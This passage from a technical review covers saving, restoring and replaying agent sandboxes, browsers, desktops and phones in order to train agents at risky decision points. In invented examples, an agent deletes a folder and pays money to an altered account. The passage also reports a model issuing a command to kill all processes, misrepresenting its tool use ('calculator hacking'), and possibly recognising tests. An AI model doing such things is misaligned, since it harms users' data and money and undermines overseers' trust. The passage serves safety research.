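SPROUT, by Liu and colleagues, does the opposite and saves the whole disk but none of the memory. After each turn, it stores the disk blocks that changed with the matching conversation. To restore, it boots a fresh microVM from the saved disk, restarts the tools and gives the model the conversation. Each branch writes to its own layer, so several can continue from one point without affecting each other.

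This works because the harness requires every command to finish before the turn ends and doesn't let the agent leave anything running in the background, so everything the agent has done that will matter later is on disk by the end of the turn. The harness would not allow the log-compression script from earlier.

The main benefit is using less storage. Liu and colleagues rejected full snapshots at every step of a long task because of the space required. Their microVMs for one benchmark had 8 GB of memory, so forty complete copies would take 320 GB for a single attempt. Snapshots that record only the changes in memory, like those in Dong and colleagues' tests of E2B, would need less. Booting isn't necessarily slow either, since Firecracker can do it in 200 milliseconds, but large applications can take far longer to get ready. Brooker and colleagues report up to 60 seconds for programs on AWS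 Lambda.

For most coding work, where an agent edits files and runs tests, a trainer loses very little by saving only files. Daytona, writing about Crab, describes 100 turns of a coding agent, of which only 8 needed a checkpoint of running processes as well as files. But a process that starts in one of those 8 turns may still be running 30 turns later, so the share of starting points that depend on memory could be much higher than 8%.

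DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), a checkpoint system from Columbia University, is designed for tasks that SPROUT's method doesn't suit. Its developers say a useful branch point may include background jobs, activated environments and terminal sessions. With SPROUT's method, an agent in the middle of debugging would lose the paused program it was examining, and an agent working in an open Python session would lose its variables.

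In a high-stakes state, rebooting can also remove the evidence of danger. In the previous section's incident with the three virtual machines, the agent could have noticed that the machines it picked had active processes, and one of them may have held unsaved work. A copy of the disk doesn't include the running processes or the unsaved work, so after a reboot those machines might look idle, and deleting them would be a more reasonable mistake.

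The reboot could instead remove the pressure from the disk-space task. On Linux, if somebody deletes a large log while a program still has it open, the space stays occupied until the program closes the file. This is a common cause of full disks on real servers. If it were part of the problem at step 40, the reboot would free the space, and the agent would find its target already met and have no reason to touch the folder.

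### What a faithful copy gets wrong

A snapshot that includes memory has the opposite weakness, because it also preserves things that should have changed since it was taken. Brooker and colleagues encountered this problem because AWS wanted to start many copies of a customer's program from one snapshot. A trainer who starts 64 branches from step 40 does much the same.

A virtual machine restored three weeks later may continue from the saved time until something corrects its clock. Processes that CRIU restores read the host's clock, so their time jumps forward at once. The agent emailed the folder's owner at step 25, perhaps an hour before step 40. If the server's clock shows a gap of three weeks instead, the owner's silence looks much more like permission. A scheduled cleanup might also run immediately because it is overdue. In a sealed sandbox, the simplest fix is to set the clock back to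 the saved time and let it run from there. This can fail if the server has to connect to real services, because those services also check the time.

**Credentials.** A login that worked at step 12 may have expired by the time the trainer loads the snapshot. In the example, an expired mail login would stop the agent from writing to the owner again, which was one of its safe options. Some credentials work only once, so even a quick restore brings back a code that the agent has already used. *ACRFence* (2026), a protection system for restored agents, keeps a log of irreversible tool calls and warns the agent before it tries to reuse such a code. The warning is useful in deployment, but in training it would be one more message absent from the original run. Passwords and keys in memory also end up in the snapshot file, so a library of saved states needs as much protection as the original servers.

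**Connections.** Network protocols are designed for one program at each end of a connection. If 64 branches are restored with the same open connection, the other end can't keep 64 separate conversations going on it. Chai and colleagues, who restore containers with running browsers, close the old connections so that each branch opens new ones. DeltaBox keeps its connections to the language model in a separate process that it never rolls back. AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells developers to check their connections after a restore and reopen them where necessary. A program that doesn't do this may show the agent an error unrelated to its task.

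**Randomness.** Most programs get random numbers from a generator, which calculates each number from a stored internal state. Two processes with the same state produce the same numbers. Suppose the agent has a Python session open at step 40 and uses it to inspect 20 random files from the old folder, and that a sample of 20 has a 30% chance of including the customer database. With 64 independent branches, about 19 would find it. If every branch restores the same generator, then the same 20 files come up each time, and either all 64 find the database or none of them do. The trainer would have 64 results but only one draw of the sample. (The agents' choices can still differ, because the model's own sampling happens outside the sandbox.)

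Linux has a partial fix for this. A virtual machine can receive a new identifier, called a VMGenID, each time it starts from a snapshot. According to Firecracker's *random for clones* page, Linux has supported this since version 5.18 and uses the identifier to refresh the kernel's random-number generator. But Chalios (2022) pointed out in *#snapsafe* that generators inside other programs stay the same, as do any supposedly unique identifiers those programs have already created. AWS's *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024) slides call the kernel's refresh "slightly racy", meaning a program might request a random number just before the refresh happens. A Linux kernel mechanism from 2026 lets ordinary programs receive a notification too, though each program still has to act on it.

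VMGenID doesn't help with branches that DeltaBox forks inside a running virtual machine, since the machine never restarts. Mbed TLS's *Random generator state cloning*, a guide for users of that encryption library, warns that forking duplicates a random generator just as cloning a virtual machine does. Brooker and colleagues describe a way to mark the generator's memory so that the kernel wipes it after a fork, which lets the program detect the fork and reseed the generator. They also explain that no such mechanism is complete, because a program may generate a value before the snapshot and use it only afterwards. Saving between turns makes this less likely but can't rule it out for programs that run continuously.

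Refreshing the random number generators gives each branch independent randomness, which a trainer needs to estimate how often the agent deletes the folder. To compare deleting the folder with moving it, the trainer might instead want both branches to use the same random numbers, so that only the choice differs.

SPROUT avoids many of these problems by booting afresh, so the new kernel and the programs it starts set up their own connections and generators. But expired logins and duplicated identifiers can still come back if they were saved in files.

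### Checking a restored server

For the disk-space server, a trainer could extend the before-and-after comparison that Chai and colleagues use into the following procedure.

1. **Record the original.** Just before the save, run a fixed set of read-only commands and keep their output: file checksums, running processes, open files, free space and the time. Run the scorer as well. None of this should enter the agent's conversation. Liu and colleagues found that checksums for a whole workspace took about 79 milliseconds, which is too slow for constant use in training but fine for an occasional check.
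2. **Restore a copy and compare.** Decide beforehand which differences are acceptable. New network connections are, but a different amount of free space isn't.
3. **Read the conversation against the machine.** If the agent compressed a log at step 18, the compressed file should be there. The sent-mail folder should contain the message from step 25.
4. **Try the available actions.** In one copy, delete the folder and confirm that the scorer reports a loss. In another, move it to the second disk and confirm that the scorer accepts it. Check that the agent can still send mail.
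5. **Run two branches side by side.** Delete the folder in one and make sure it survives in the other and in the saved state. Then draw random numbers from any long-running program in both. They should differ, unless the trainer wants the same luck in each.
6. **Repeat the checks after a few weeks.** A copy that worked on the first day can fail later because of a clock or an expired login.

A trainer can also test whether the age of the copy affects the agent's behaviour by comparing a batch of attempts from the old copy with a batch from a fresh one. The trainer can't use the original run for this comparison because it can continue only once, and one outcome isn't enough to estimate a rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in how often the agent deletes the folder, the trainer would need about 430 attempts from each copy.

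## Saving and restoring browser, desktop and phone sessions

Agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing have sessions that are harder to save than a coding agent's. Liu and colleagues can rebuild a coding agent's machine from its disk alone because every program the agent starts has finished by the end of the turn. But a browser stays open for the whole task and holds much of its state in memory, and the website it displays stores its own data, often on another machine.

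### The layers of a browser session

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for £48,000 through its bank's website. By step 30 the agent has logged in, picked the supplier from a list of saved payees, and typed the amount and a reference. It only has to press Pay, and the bank can't recall the money afterwards. But somebody has recently changed the supplier's saved account number, which no longer matches the invoice. The page shows the number only if the agent opens a panel marked Details, and a careful agent would open it and compare. (This example is invented too.)

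Some of this session is easy to save. The page's address is a line of text. Cookies are small pieces of text that the browser stores for a site and sends back with each request, and the bank uses one to recognise that the agent has logged in. Local storage is a larger store in the browser that the page's code can read. Tools that control a browser, such as Playwright, can export cookies and local storage to a file.

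The rest is harder to save and restore. The supplier's account number is in the memory of the page's JavaScript program. The amount and the reference exist only in the half-filled form. The page may be waiting for the bank to answer a request, such as a check of the supplier's name. The bank's server also has its own record of the session, including the login and a draft payment.

| Layer | Saved storage file | Checkpoint of the browser's processes and files | Snapshot of the whole machine |
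|---|---|---|---|
| Address and page | No; the trainer can note the address, but reloading it gives a fresh page | Yes | Yes |
| Cookies and local storage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| JavaScript memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Half-filled form | No, unless the site keeps drafts in local storage | Yes | Yes |
| Pending requests | No | No, if the restore closes the connection | Only if the server is on the same machine |
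| The server's record | No | Only if the checkpoint includes the server | Only if the server is on the same machine |

Restoring only the storage file gives the trainer a logged-in browser with an empty form, provided the bank's server still accepts the login. The agent's history includes typing £48,000, but the amount field is blank. The agent will probably fill in the form again, so the episode starts several steps before the decision.

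A checkpoint of the browser restores the amount, the reference and the account number behind the Details panel. But if an earlier branch pressed Pay, the bank has turned the draft into a payment, and the next branch may get an error when it presses the same button. The trainer can fix this only if the bank's site is a test copy, because a snapshot can't include a real bank's records. If the copy runs on the same machine as the browser, a snapshot of the whole machine restores both. Otherwise, the trainer has to save and restore the copy separately, at the same moment as the browser.

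### Checkpointing a running browser

Chai and colleagues save browser sessions with CRIU and Podman, a program for running containers. CRIU saves the browser's processes, including the JavaScript memory, and Podman adds the files that have changed in the container. They take each checkpoint between the agent's actions, and the original session can then continue. To start a branch, they restore the checkpoint into another container, with the old network connections closed, and load the agent's context with it.

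Besides the before-and-after comparison described earlier, they check that the app's server responds and that they can take a screenshot.

They timed this on the browser-based simulated phone from *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) and on CUA-Gym-Hub, a set of imitation web apps from *CUA-Gym* (2026).

| Environment | Restoring a checkpoint | Repeating ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| MobileGym | 2.97 s | 15.7 s |
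| CUA-Gym-Hub | 3.21 s | 11.3 s |

A restore therefore takes about as long as repeating two or three steps, and the time saved grows with the length of the history. If every step takes equally long, repeating 40 steps on MobileGym would take about 63 seconds. Setting up the 59 attempts from the first section's example, one after another, would take about an hour by repeating steps and three minutes with checkpoints.

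Chai and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't prove that the two states are equivalent. On the payment form, a different account number wouldn't change a screenshot taken with the Details panel closed, and it wouldn't change the score until somebody presses Pay. To catch a wrong number, the trainer would have to open the panel in a spare copy.

Even a checkpoint taken between actions may capture a page that is still loading, because a click can finish well before the server replies. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles slow pages by counting unanswered requests. It shows the agent the next screen only after a quiet period, such as half a second with no requests outstanding, and reports an error if the page never becomes quiet. This rule is meant to stop agents from acting on outdated pages, but a trainer could also apply it before saving a checkpoint.

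Old requests can also interfere with a restored session. In the payment example, an old request might confirm the draft in a newly restored session. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lets many branches share one running copy of a website's software, while each branch has its own database changes, login sessions, caches and browser profile. To move a branch to another state, it blocks new requests, lets current ones finish, prepares all the parts, and switches them together. In 100 stress tests, this never exposed a mixture of old and new state, whereas a mixture appeared in all 100 without these precautions. The tests deliberately provoked the fault, so they don't measure how common it is in ordinary use, and Yan and colleagues say the system still needs testing on a wider range of tasks that change data.

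### Saving a whole desktop

If an agent uses desktop programs as well as a browser, saving its session requires a snapshot of the whole virtual machine. In *OS-Wizard*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) use such snapshots to collect demonstrations of scientific and office software. Each checkpoint pairs a disk image with a file that holds the machine's memory, processor state and device state. To save a checkpoint, their software pauses the machine, writes the memory file, shuts the machine down and preserves the disk. It then restarts the machine from the pair, with a new writable layer on top of the disk. To restore an older checkpoint, it discards the current layer and starts the machine from the older pair.

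The simulated graphics card that Liu, Ding and colleagues first used did not restore reliably, so they removed it and had the desktop draw to a virtual screen in ordinary memory, which the snapshot already includes.

They save only some of the states they visit, preferring early ones and ones that follow a big change on the screen. To reach any other state, their software loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeats the remaining actions, comparing each screen with the recorded screenshot. If they don't match, it retries the step up to ten times. Retrying is reasonable for exploring menus, but if the step is pressing Pay, the first click might have worked even though the screen looked wrong, and a second could send the money twice. A trainer who wants to start just before a dangerous action should save that exact state.

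### Where test environments let an agent start

Most public test environments were built to start each task from the beginning. *WebArena* (2023) packages each of its test websites, together with its data, as a Docker image. To reset a site, the tester deletes its container and starts a new one from the original image. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) automates this step. *Environment Maps* (2026), which reports results on 812 tasks using the newer WebArena Verified scorer, still fully resets the containers before each evaluation run. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a successor with 20 self-hosted applications, resets them before every task. *WebHarbor* (2026) rebuilds 153 real websites as resettable local copies, and its tasks include purchases and bookings.

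Other researchers have made it possible for an agent to start later in a task. Lu and colleagues replace WebArena's Docker containers with a kind that they can clone while it is running. The new containers also start faster because they copy only the disk blocks that change. A new shopping site took 1.78 seconds to launch and used 28 MiB of storage, compared with 8.96 seconds and 6.78 GiB under Docker. Yan and colleagues can save and branch WebArena's sites and OSWorld's desktops.

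*OSWorld* (2024) tests agents on full desktops. It resets the virtual machine from a snapshot, then follows a configuration file to download files, open programs and arrange windows. *Spider2-V* (2024) extends this setup with browser scripts that can sign in to an account or click through to a particular page. A similar script could also fill in a payment form before the agent takes over. The browser would then contain a real, filled-in form, but the agent would need a written history of the earlier steps because the script took them.

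*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the current successor, has 108 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task. The benchmark's 31 self-hosted websites include an email service and a bank. Each site stores its data as JSON, a structured text format, and uses a cookie to keep each agent's data separate. The task setup writes the starting JSON, and task authors can inspect, edit, save and download it.

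A trainer could therefore save the bank's record at step 200 and load it into a new episode. But that record may not include text the agent has typed but not submitted, and it doesn't cover desktop programs, so the trainer would also need a snapshot of the virtual machine. In some tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent works. The trainer would need to save which ones had already arrived, or the restored episode might repeat or skip messages.

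| Environment | How it resets or restores | Possible starting points |
|---|---|---|
| *WebArena* | New container from the original image | Beginning of the task |
| *WebArena-Pro* | Container returns to its original data | Beginning of the task |
| *WEBSERV* | Clone of a running container | Any saved step |
| *CUA-Sandbox* | Private copy of each branch's data | Any saved step |
| *OSWorld* | Virtual-machine snapshot, then setup commands | Beginning of the task |
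| *OSWorld 2.0* | JSON for the websites, plus desktop setup | Beginning of the task; the websites' data can also come from a later step |
| *OS-Wizard* | Disk image with matching memory file | Any saved step, or a later one after repeating actions |
| *MobileGym* | JSON for the whole simulated phone | Any saved step |

*MCPWorld* (2025) deliberately saves only an application's stored user data, not its running process. This makes resets fast but loses anything the agent hasn't saved. *LegacyWorld* (2026) resets more thoroughly by giving each run a fresh Windows virtual machine and discarding its changes afterwards.

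*SCUBA* (2025) tests agents on Salesforce, a hosted business platform where a full reset means creating a new organisation account. Doing this would be impractical for large-scale testing, so SCUBA undoes only the changes it expects each task to cause. If the agent deletes something else, the damage could remain for the next attempt. The method is therefore poorly suited to safety training, which often focuses on unexpected damage.

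### Phones

Phone apps raise the same difficulties because their state is split between the device and remote servers. Wu, Hao and colleagues compared test environments for phone agents. AndroidWorld saves the apps' data, AndroidLab and MobileWorld save the whole emulated phone, and MobileBench-OL, which uses physical phones and real apps, offers no snapshots.

MobileGym separates large, mostly fixed data, such as posts and products, from the smaller set an agent can change. It stores the changeable data as JSON, which it can save and restore in milliseconds, so the trainer can undo a bank transfer or an account closure after every attempt. A new simulated phone starts in about 3 seconds, compared with 78 seconds for AndroidWorld.

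The JSON is also useful for scoring. MobileGym compares the whole phone's data before and after an episode and flags any change the task didn't call for. Across nine agents, between 4.7% and 14.5% of episodes contained such a change. A scorer that checked only whether the requested payment went through would miss a message the agent had sent to the wrong person.

The simulated apps leave out much of what happens on a real company's servers. They have no fraud checks or sudden delays unless somebody adds them to the JSON. Wu, Hao and colleagues found that 95.1% of the improvement from training in the simulator carried over to a real phone on 59 tasks. That is encouraging for ordinary tasks, but they excluded eight others because these involved irreversible actions or account data they couldn't reproduce, so the result offers little evidence about whether caution with real money would also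 carry over.

### One action or the rest of the episode

A trainer who only wants to judge the agent's next action doesn't need a working session, because the action never has to be carried out. It is enough to give the model the task, the written history and the current screenshot, and to give the scorer a rule for good and bad actions. In one stage of their training, Chai and colleagues have the model produce a single action and compare it with an expert's. A click counts as a match if it lands within 5% of the screen's width and height from the expert's click. On the payment form, the scorer could reward opening the Details panel and give nothing for pressing Pay.

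The matching rule has to catch the errors that would cause harm. Chai and colleagues count any typed text as a match for any other, so an agent that typed £480,000 instead of £48,000 would be marked correct. That may be acceptable for teaching an agent to find the right box, but in a payment task the rule would need to check the amount.

A single action also shows little about how the agent would use the evidence it finds. One agent might open the panel, see the wrong account number and stop, while another might open it, fail to notice the error and pay. Both would get the same score for their first click. To tell them apart, the trainer has to let them continue, which a screenshot doesn't allow because the agent can't open the panel in it.

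## Replaying logged trajectories

Developers often have logs of an agent's work but no snapshots. They can still use a log to return an agent to step 40 in two ways. In re-execution, they run the logged actions again on a fresh copy of the starting environment, which rebuilds the server. In resampling, they give a model the logged text and ask for its next step, which doesn't require a server.

### Running the disk-space log again

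In re-execution, a simple program stands in for the model until the moment of interest. For the disk-space task, it would work like this:

1. Set up a server as it was before step 1, with the same files, software versions and clock, and a test mailbox in place of the owner's real one.
2. Run the first action in the log exactly as the agent wrote it.
3. Compare the result with the logged result.
4. If they match, go on to the next action. If they don't, stop and record the step.
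5. After step 39, compare the server with anything the log reveals about the original, such as the sizes of the compressed files.
6. Give the model the logged context and let it choose step 40.

The program doesn't have the model choose steps 1 to 39 again, because the model might choose differently. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the outputs of provider-hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Providers also change their models, so *NovaFabric* (2026), a recording tool for agents, treats sending the same prompt a month later as a new experiment.

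Replaying recorded actions is useful when an environment can't save its state. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) restores saved states in Minesweeper and Sokoban, but in two text-based simulations, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, it resets the task and repeats the recorded actions. Replaying works only if the same action always has the same effect and any outside state can also be reset.

### How a replay drifts

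A company server meets neither condition reliably. Suppose that at step 8 the agent deleted temporary files more than 30 days old. If the trainer replays the log a month later without setting the clock back, the same command also deletes files that were too new to delete the first time. And if a compression job takes longer than it did originally, the replay may check free space before the job has finished.

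Changes to software or web pages can also make a replay diverge from the log. If the agent installed a disk-usage tool at step 10, the replay may install a newer version that sorts its output differently. A new banner on an admin page can push a button down, so a logged click at the old position hits something else.

Random values cause trouble when a later action depends on them. Suppose step 14 created a temporary folder with a random name, and step 15 deleted it by that name. In the replay the folder has a different name, so step 15 fails and the folder stays on the disk.

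Comparing each replayed result with the log shows where the replay first went wrong. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict replay mode that stops with an error at the first event that differs from the record. The first difference is the most useful because later ones may only be its consequences. If step 15 fails to delete the folder, every later reading of free space will be wrong, but only step 15 needs fixing.

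An exact comparison also stops at harmless differences, such as the time printed beside a file. The trainer can tell the program to ignore such differences, but a program that ignores all dates will also miss a change in the old folder's last-modified date, which is part of what makes the folder look abandoned.

Sometimes even the starting files are missing. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds users' workspaces from coding agents' logs, filling gaps by inference or from public sources. It then reruns the logged tool calls, and a model scores how well each result agrees with the log, from 0 to 1. The replay score is the average of these scores, and low-scoring calls show which files or packages to repair before the next attempt. The mean replay score was 0.9175, and 82.6% of the workspaces passed.

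The average match score across replayed calls is a reasonable guide for repairs but a poor test of whether a high-stakes state has been preserved. If 39 of 40 calls match perfectly and the other returns an empty backup catalogue, the average is 0.975, even though the agent no longer has the evidence it needed.

### How small differences add up

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of diverging from the log, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 steps replay cleanly is

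0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about a third of replays fail. Longer tasks do much worse. The last column of the table uses 318 steps, the average number of tool calls that Claude Opus 4.7 needed on OSWorld 2.0.

| Chance of divergence per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% | 73% |
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 4% |
| 5% | 60% | 13% | almost 0% |

Retrying a failed replay works if the differences are random, and at a 67% success rate the trainer would need 1.5 attempts on average. Real drift often has a fixed cause, however. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates by writing code. They replayed each run twice under each setup, and both attempts always had the same pass-or-fail result.

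With the original settings, as far as Liu and Lu could reconstruct them, 42 of the 71 runs passed. The failures were concentrated in runs that logged in repeatedly. All 41 runs with at most one login request passed, compared with 1 of the 30 with more. Each login produced a token with a randomly chosen expiry time, which appeared in the output. Only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 steps passed, which resembles the compounding in the table, but most of these failures disappeared when Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before every step. That change helped far more than retrying could, and 68 of the 71 runs then passed, including 21 of the 24 long ones.

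Their results also show that printed output can mislead in both directions. Of the 29 runs that failed at first, 25 stopped because of the expiry text. When Liu and Lu ran the rest of the logged code, 24 of those runs finished with the right database and score, and the other didn't finish. In the remaining 4 runs, all the output matched but the database was different.

### When a matching replay still isn't enough

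A trainer needs the rebuilt server to respond correctly to whatever the agent does next, including actions that aren't in the log. Liu and Lu tested this by rebuilding a 65-step run twice, once with and once without resetting the generator. The two copies had the same output, database contents and score. When they then tried new actions, a request for a password-reset code got the same reply in both copies but left different data in the database.

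A test of login tokens found a more serious difference. After logout, one copy still accepted the agent's first token, while the other rejected it. The app kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing the databases could not reveal this difference. On the disk-space server, a similar fault could determine whether the agent can still reach the backup catalogue. This was one case in an old version of one simulated environment, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

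*Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a training system for an office-work model that includes checks like these. The system can restore a snapshot or rebuild the starting environment and repeat the logged actions. In both cases, it accepts the result only if fingerprints of the state match and the grader's requirements are met. The trainer can then start several attempts from the same point. If the environment has drifted, the system rejects the replay so that server failures aren't counted as the model's.

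### OpenAI's replay of its own incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI reported replaying a small set of internal environments in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity.

In one of the missed actions, the model's commands kept hanging, and it issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command happened to time out and never ran. A trainer who wants to teach good choices should still penalise it, because the same command might run on a faster server.

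OpenAI warns that a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices are random and the reconstruction is imperfect. So a replay without misbehaviour is hard to interpret. If a retrained agent doesn't delete the folder, it may have learned caution, or the replay may be missing whatever led the old agent to delete it.

A control run helps separate the two. The trainer runs the old model through the same replay and counts how often it repeats the mistake. If the old model deletes the folder in 12 of 20 attempts and the new model in 1 of 20, the replay can still prompt the mistake and the new model handles it better. If neither model ever deletes the folder, the replay provides little evidence about the new one.

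### Asking only for the next step

Resampling skips the server and works on the text:

1. Choose the point in the log where the model should take over.
2. Remove everything after it, including the original action and any reasoning that led to it.
3. Rebuild the prompt as the harness would have sent it, with the same instructions and tool descriptions.
4. Ask the model for its next step, as many times as needed.
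5. Score the proposed actions without carrying them out.

The trainer cuts the disk-space log just before step 40 and samples 100 versions of the next step. Perhaps 5 would delete the folder, 60 would look inside it, and 35 would write to the owner or the administrator.

A prompt rebuilt from a chat log may differ from the one the model saw. Models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the same words can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. *Occamy-1.0* warns that converting tokens to text and back can change them, and that the harness may leave some content out of the log. Its training system therefore saves the tokens themselves.

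Choosing where to cut the trajectory is harder. Suppose the agent wrote at step 38 that the owner's silence meant the folder was abandoned. By step 40 it may only be carrying out that decision, and a model that reads the sentence as its own conclusion may well carry it out too. In a similar example from Shah, an agent issues a refund it shouldn't, but it had decided to do so one step earlier.

To find that step, Shah has the model choose again at each point and finish the run several times. The cut belongs at the latest step where choosing again still clearly changes the outcome. Shah tested the method only on small artificial examples with known answers, and it requires tools that are safe to run repeatedly. For the disk-space log, it might put the cut at step 38 rather than step 40.

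### Going further than one step

If the model opens a folder during replay, the log can supply the listing only if the original agent also opened that folder. Otherwise, the listing has to come from another source. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a fixed list of responses isn't enough once an agent makes different queries.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a logged history with live tools in systems where several models work together on web tasks. The software restarts the system and answers each request with the logged result if the request matches the log. At a chosen point, it switches to live models and tools. Across 536 failed runs, this reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% for starting the task again. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the replay reused two or three steps, and about 26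 when it reused nine or more.

The live part could still differ from the original run. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request normally but refused it during the replay because of too many requests.

In the disk-space task, the server would also stop matching the agent's history because, as Luan and colleagues point out, returning a logged success message doesn't repeat the change it describes. A trainer who wants the agent to continue for several steps should re-execute the log to rebuild the server, then use the logged text as the agent's context.

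### Replaying ChatGPT conversations before a release

The largest study of resampling is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to predict how a new model will behave and calls the method deployment simulation. The researchers pick messages at random from users' recent conversations with an older model, keep everything up to and including each message, and have the new model write the next response. Other models then grade the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The share of bad responses is the forecast, which the researchers check after the release by grading real conversations in the same way.

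The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

Williams and colleagues tested whether deployment simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common from one model to the next. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, they report a narrower lead of 20 correct predictions to 16.

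An even simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had, did about as well overall as deployment simulation because many of the rates barely changed. Deployment simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but had no advantage on the study's main accuracy score. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but they can't tell before the release which categories will have them.

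OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast, off by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

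A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because the new model is continuing conversations that an older model took part in. (A prefix that the current model didn't produce is called off-policy.) Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 continuing its own conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | The environment |
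| GPT-5.4 continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 continuing its own | The prefixes |
| GPT-5.4 continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | Both |

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the responses with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected this.

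This is a reason for a trainer with limited time to fix the tools before worrying about which model wrote the history. But the result may not carry over to agents. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and in a chat the user writes much of the prefix. In the disk-space log, nearly everything before step 40 is the older agent's choice or a result of its choices. Williams and colleagues also tested coding agents, with another model writing the tool results, but they used ChatGPT conversations to separate the two kinds of error.

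### Can the model tell?

Williams and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. They gave complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each conversation was real use or a test.

| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% |
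| Conventional evaluations | 98.9–100% |

The 5.4% are false alarms, and many seem to come from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The conventional evaluations were easy to spot by formats such as exam-style questions.

This is good evidence that real prefixes make a test look like ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about borrowed histories, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations in this test. Whether a model notices that somebody else wrote its past turns, known as prefill awareness, is a separate question.

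### Finding the dangerous moments

A random sample suits forecasting because it contains each situation about as often as real use does. For the same reason, it contains very few catastrophes. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

With the invented numbers from the first section, one disk-cleaning episode in 2,000 reaches a decision like the one about the folder. Each episode has 40 steps, so a randomly chosen step has a 1 in 80,000 chance of being that decision. A million random steps would contain about 12 such decisions, and an agent with a 5% error rate would probably get all of them right.

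Deployment simulation cuts conversations after a user's message, and the administrator sent only one, at the beginning, so it would not start at those steps. To start there, the trainer has to cut the trajectory in the middle of the agent's own work.

A better approach is to search the logs for commands that delete, overwrite, pay or send, then keep those that follow an unanswered question or a warning. If the search kept only the 0.8% of tool calls that Anthropic's classifier marked as irreversible, and the folder decision was always among them, its share would rise from 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 640. Refused commands, sessions that a monitor paused and users' complaints are also good places to look.

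The search has to cover what the agent wrote as well as what it did, because a search for harmful commands alone misses trajectories in which the agent considered deleting the folder but decided against it. These are just as useful, since the trainer removes the original decision anyway.

The search should also use only what the agent could have known at the time, so that the sample includes both old folders that were safe to delete and valuable ones.

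A sample that favours dangerous moments doesn't directly give the real rate of failure, so Williams and colleagues suggest correcting for the bias. If the search selects 1% of steps and the model fails at 2% of those, these failures make up 0.02% of all steps. The trainer then has to add an estimate for the failures the search missed. Training alone doesn't need this correction, since its purpose is to practise the decision rather than to measure how often it occurs.

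### What privacy leaves out

OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying information first. The ChatGPT part of the study excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API traffic, and Codex. Those exclusions cover much of the work in which an agent might delete a company's records. For the coding-agent tests, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI staff.

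Researchers outside OpenAI could use WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to release. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to be useful for chat, but the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and contain few of the tool calls a trainer would need for the folder.

Removing personal details can also damage a high-stakes state. A list of customers' names may be the only sign that a folder matters, and replacing every name with "removed" erases that sign. Using a consistent invented name for each customer would preserve it. To re-execute the trajectory, the trainer needs the company's files, or a convincing substitute, as well as the text.

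### Using the same logs for training

Deployment simulation is an evaluation method. Williams and colleagues graded the new responses to predict how a model would behave, not to train it. A trainer could start from the same prefixes and turn the grades into rewards, but several things would change.

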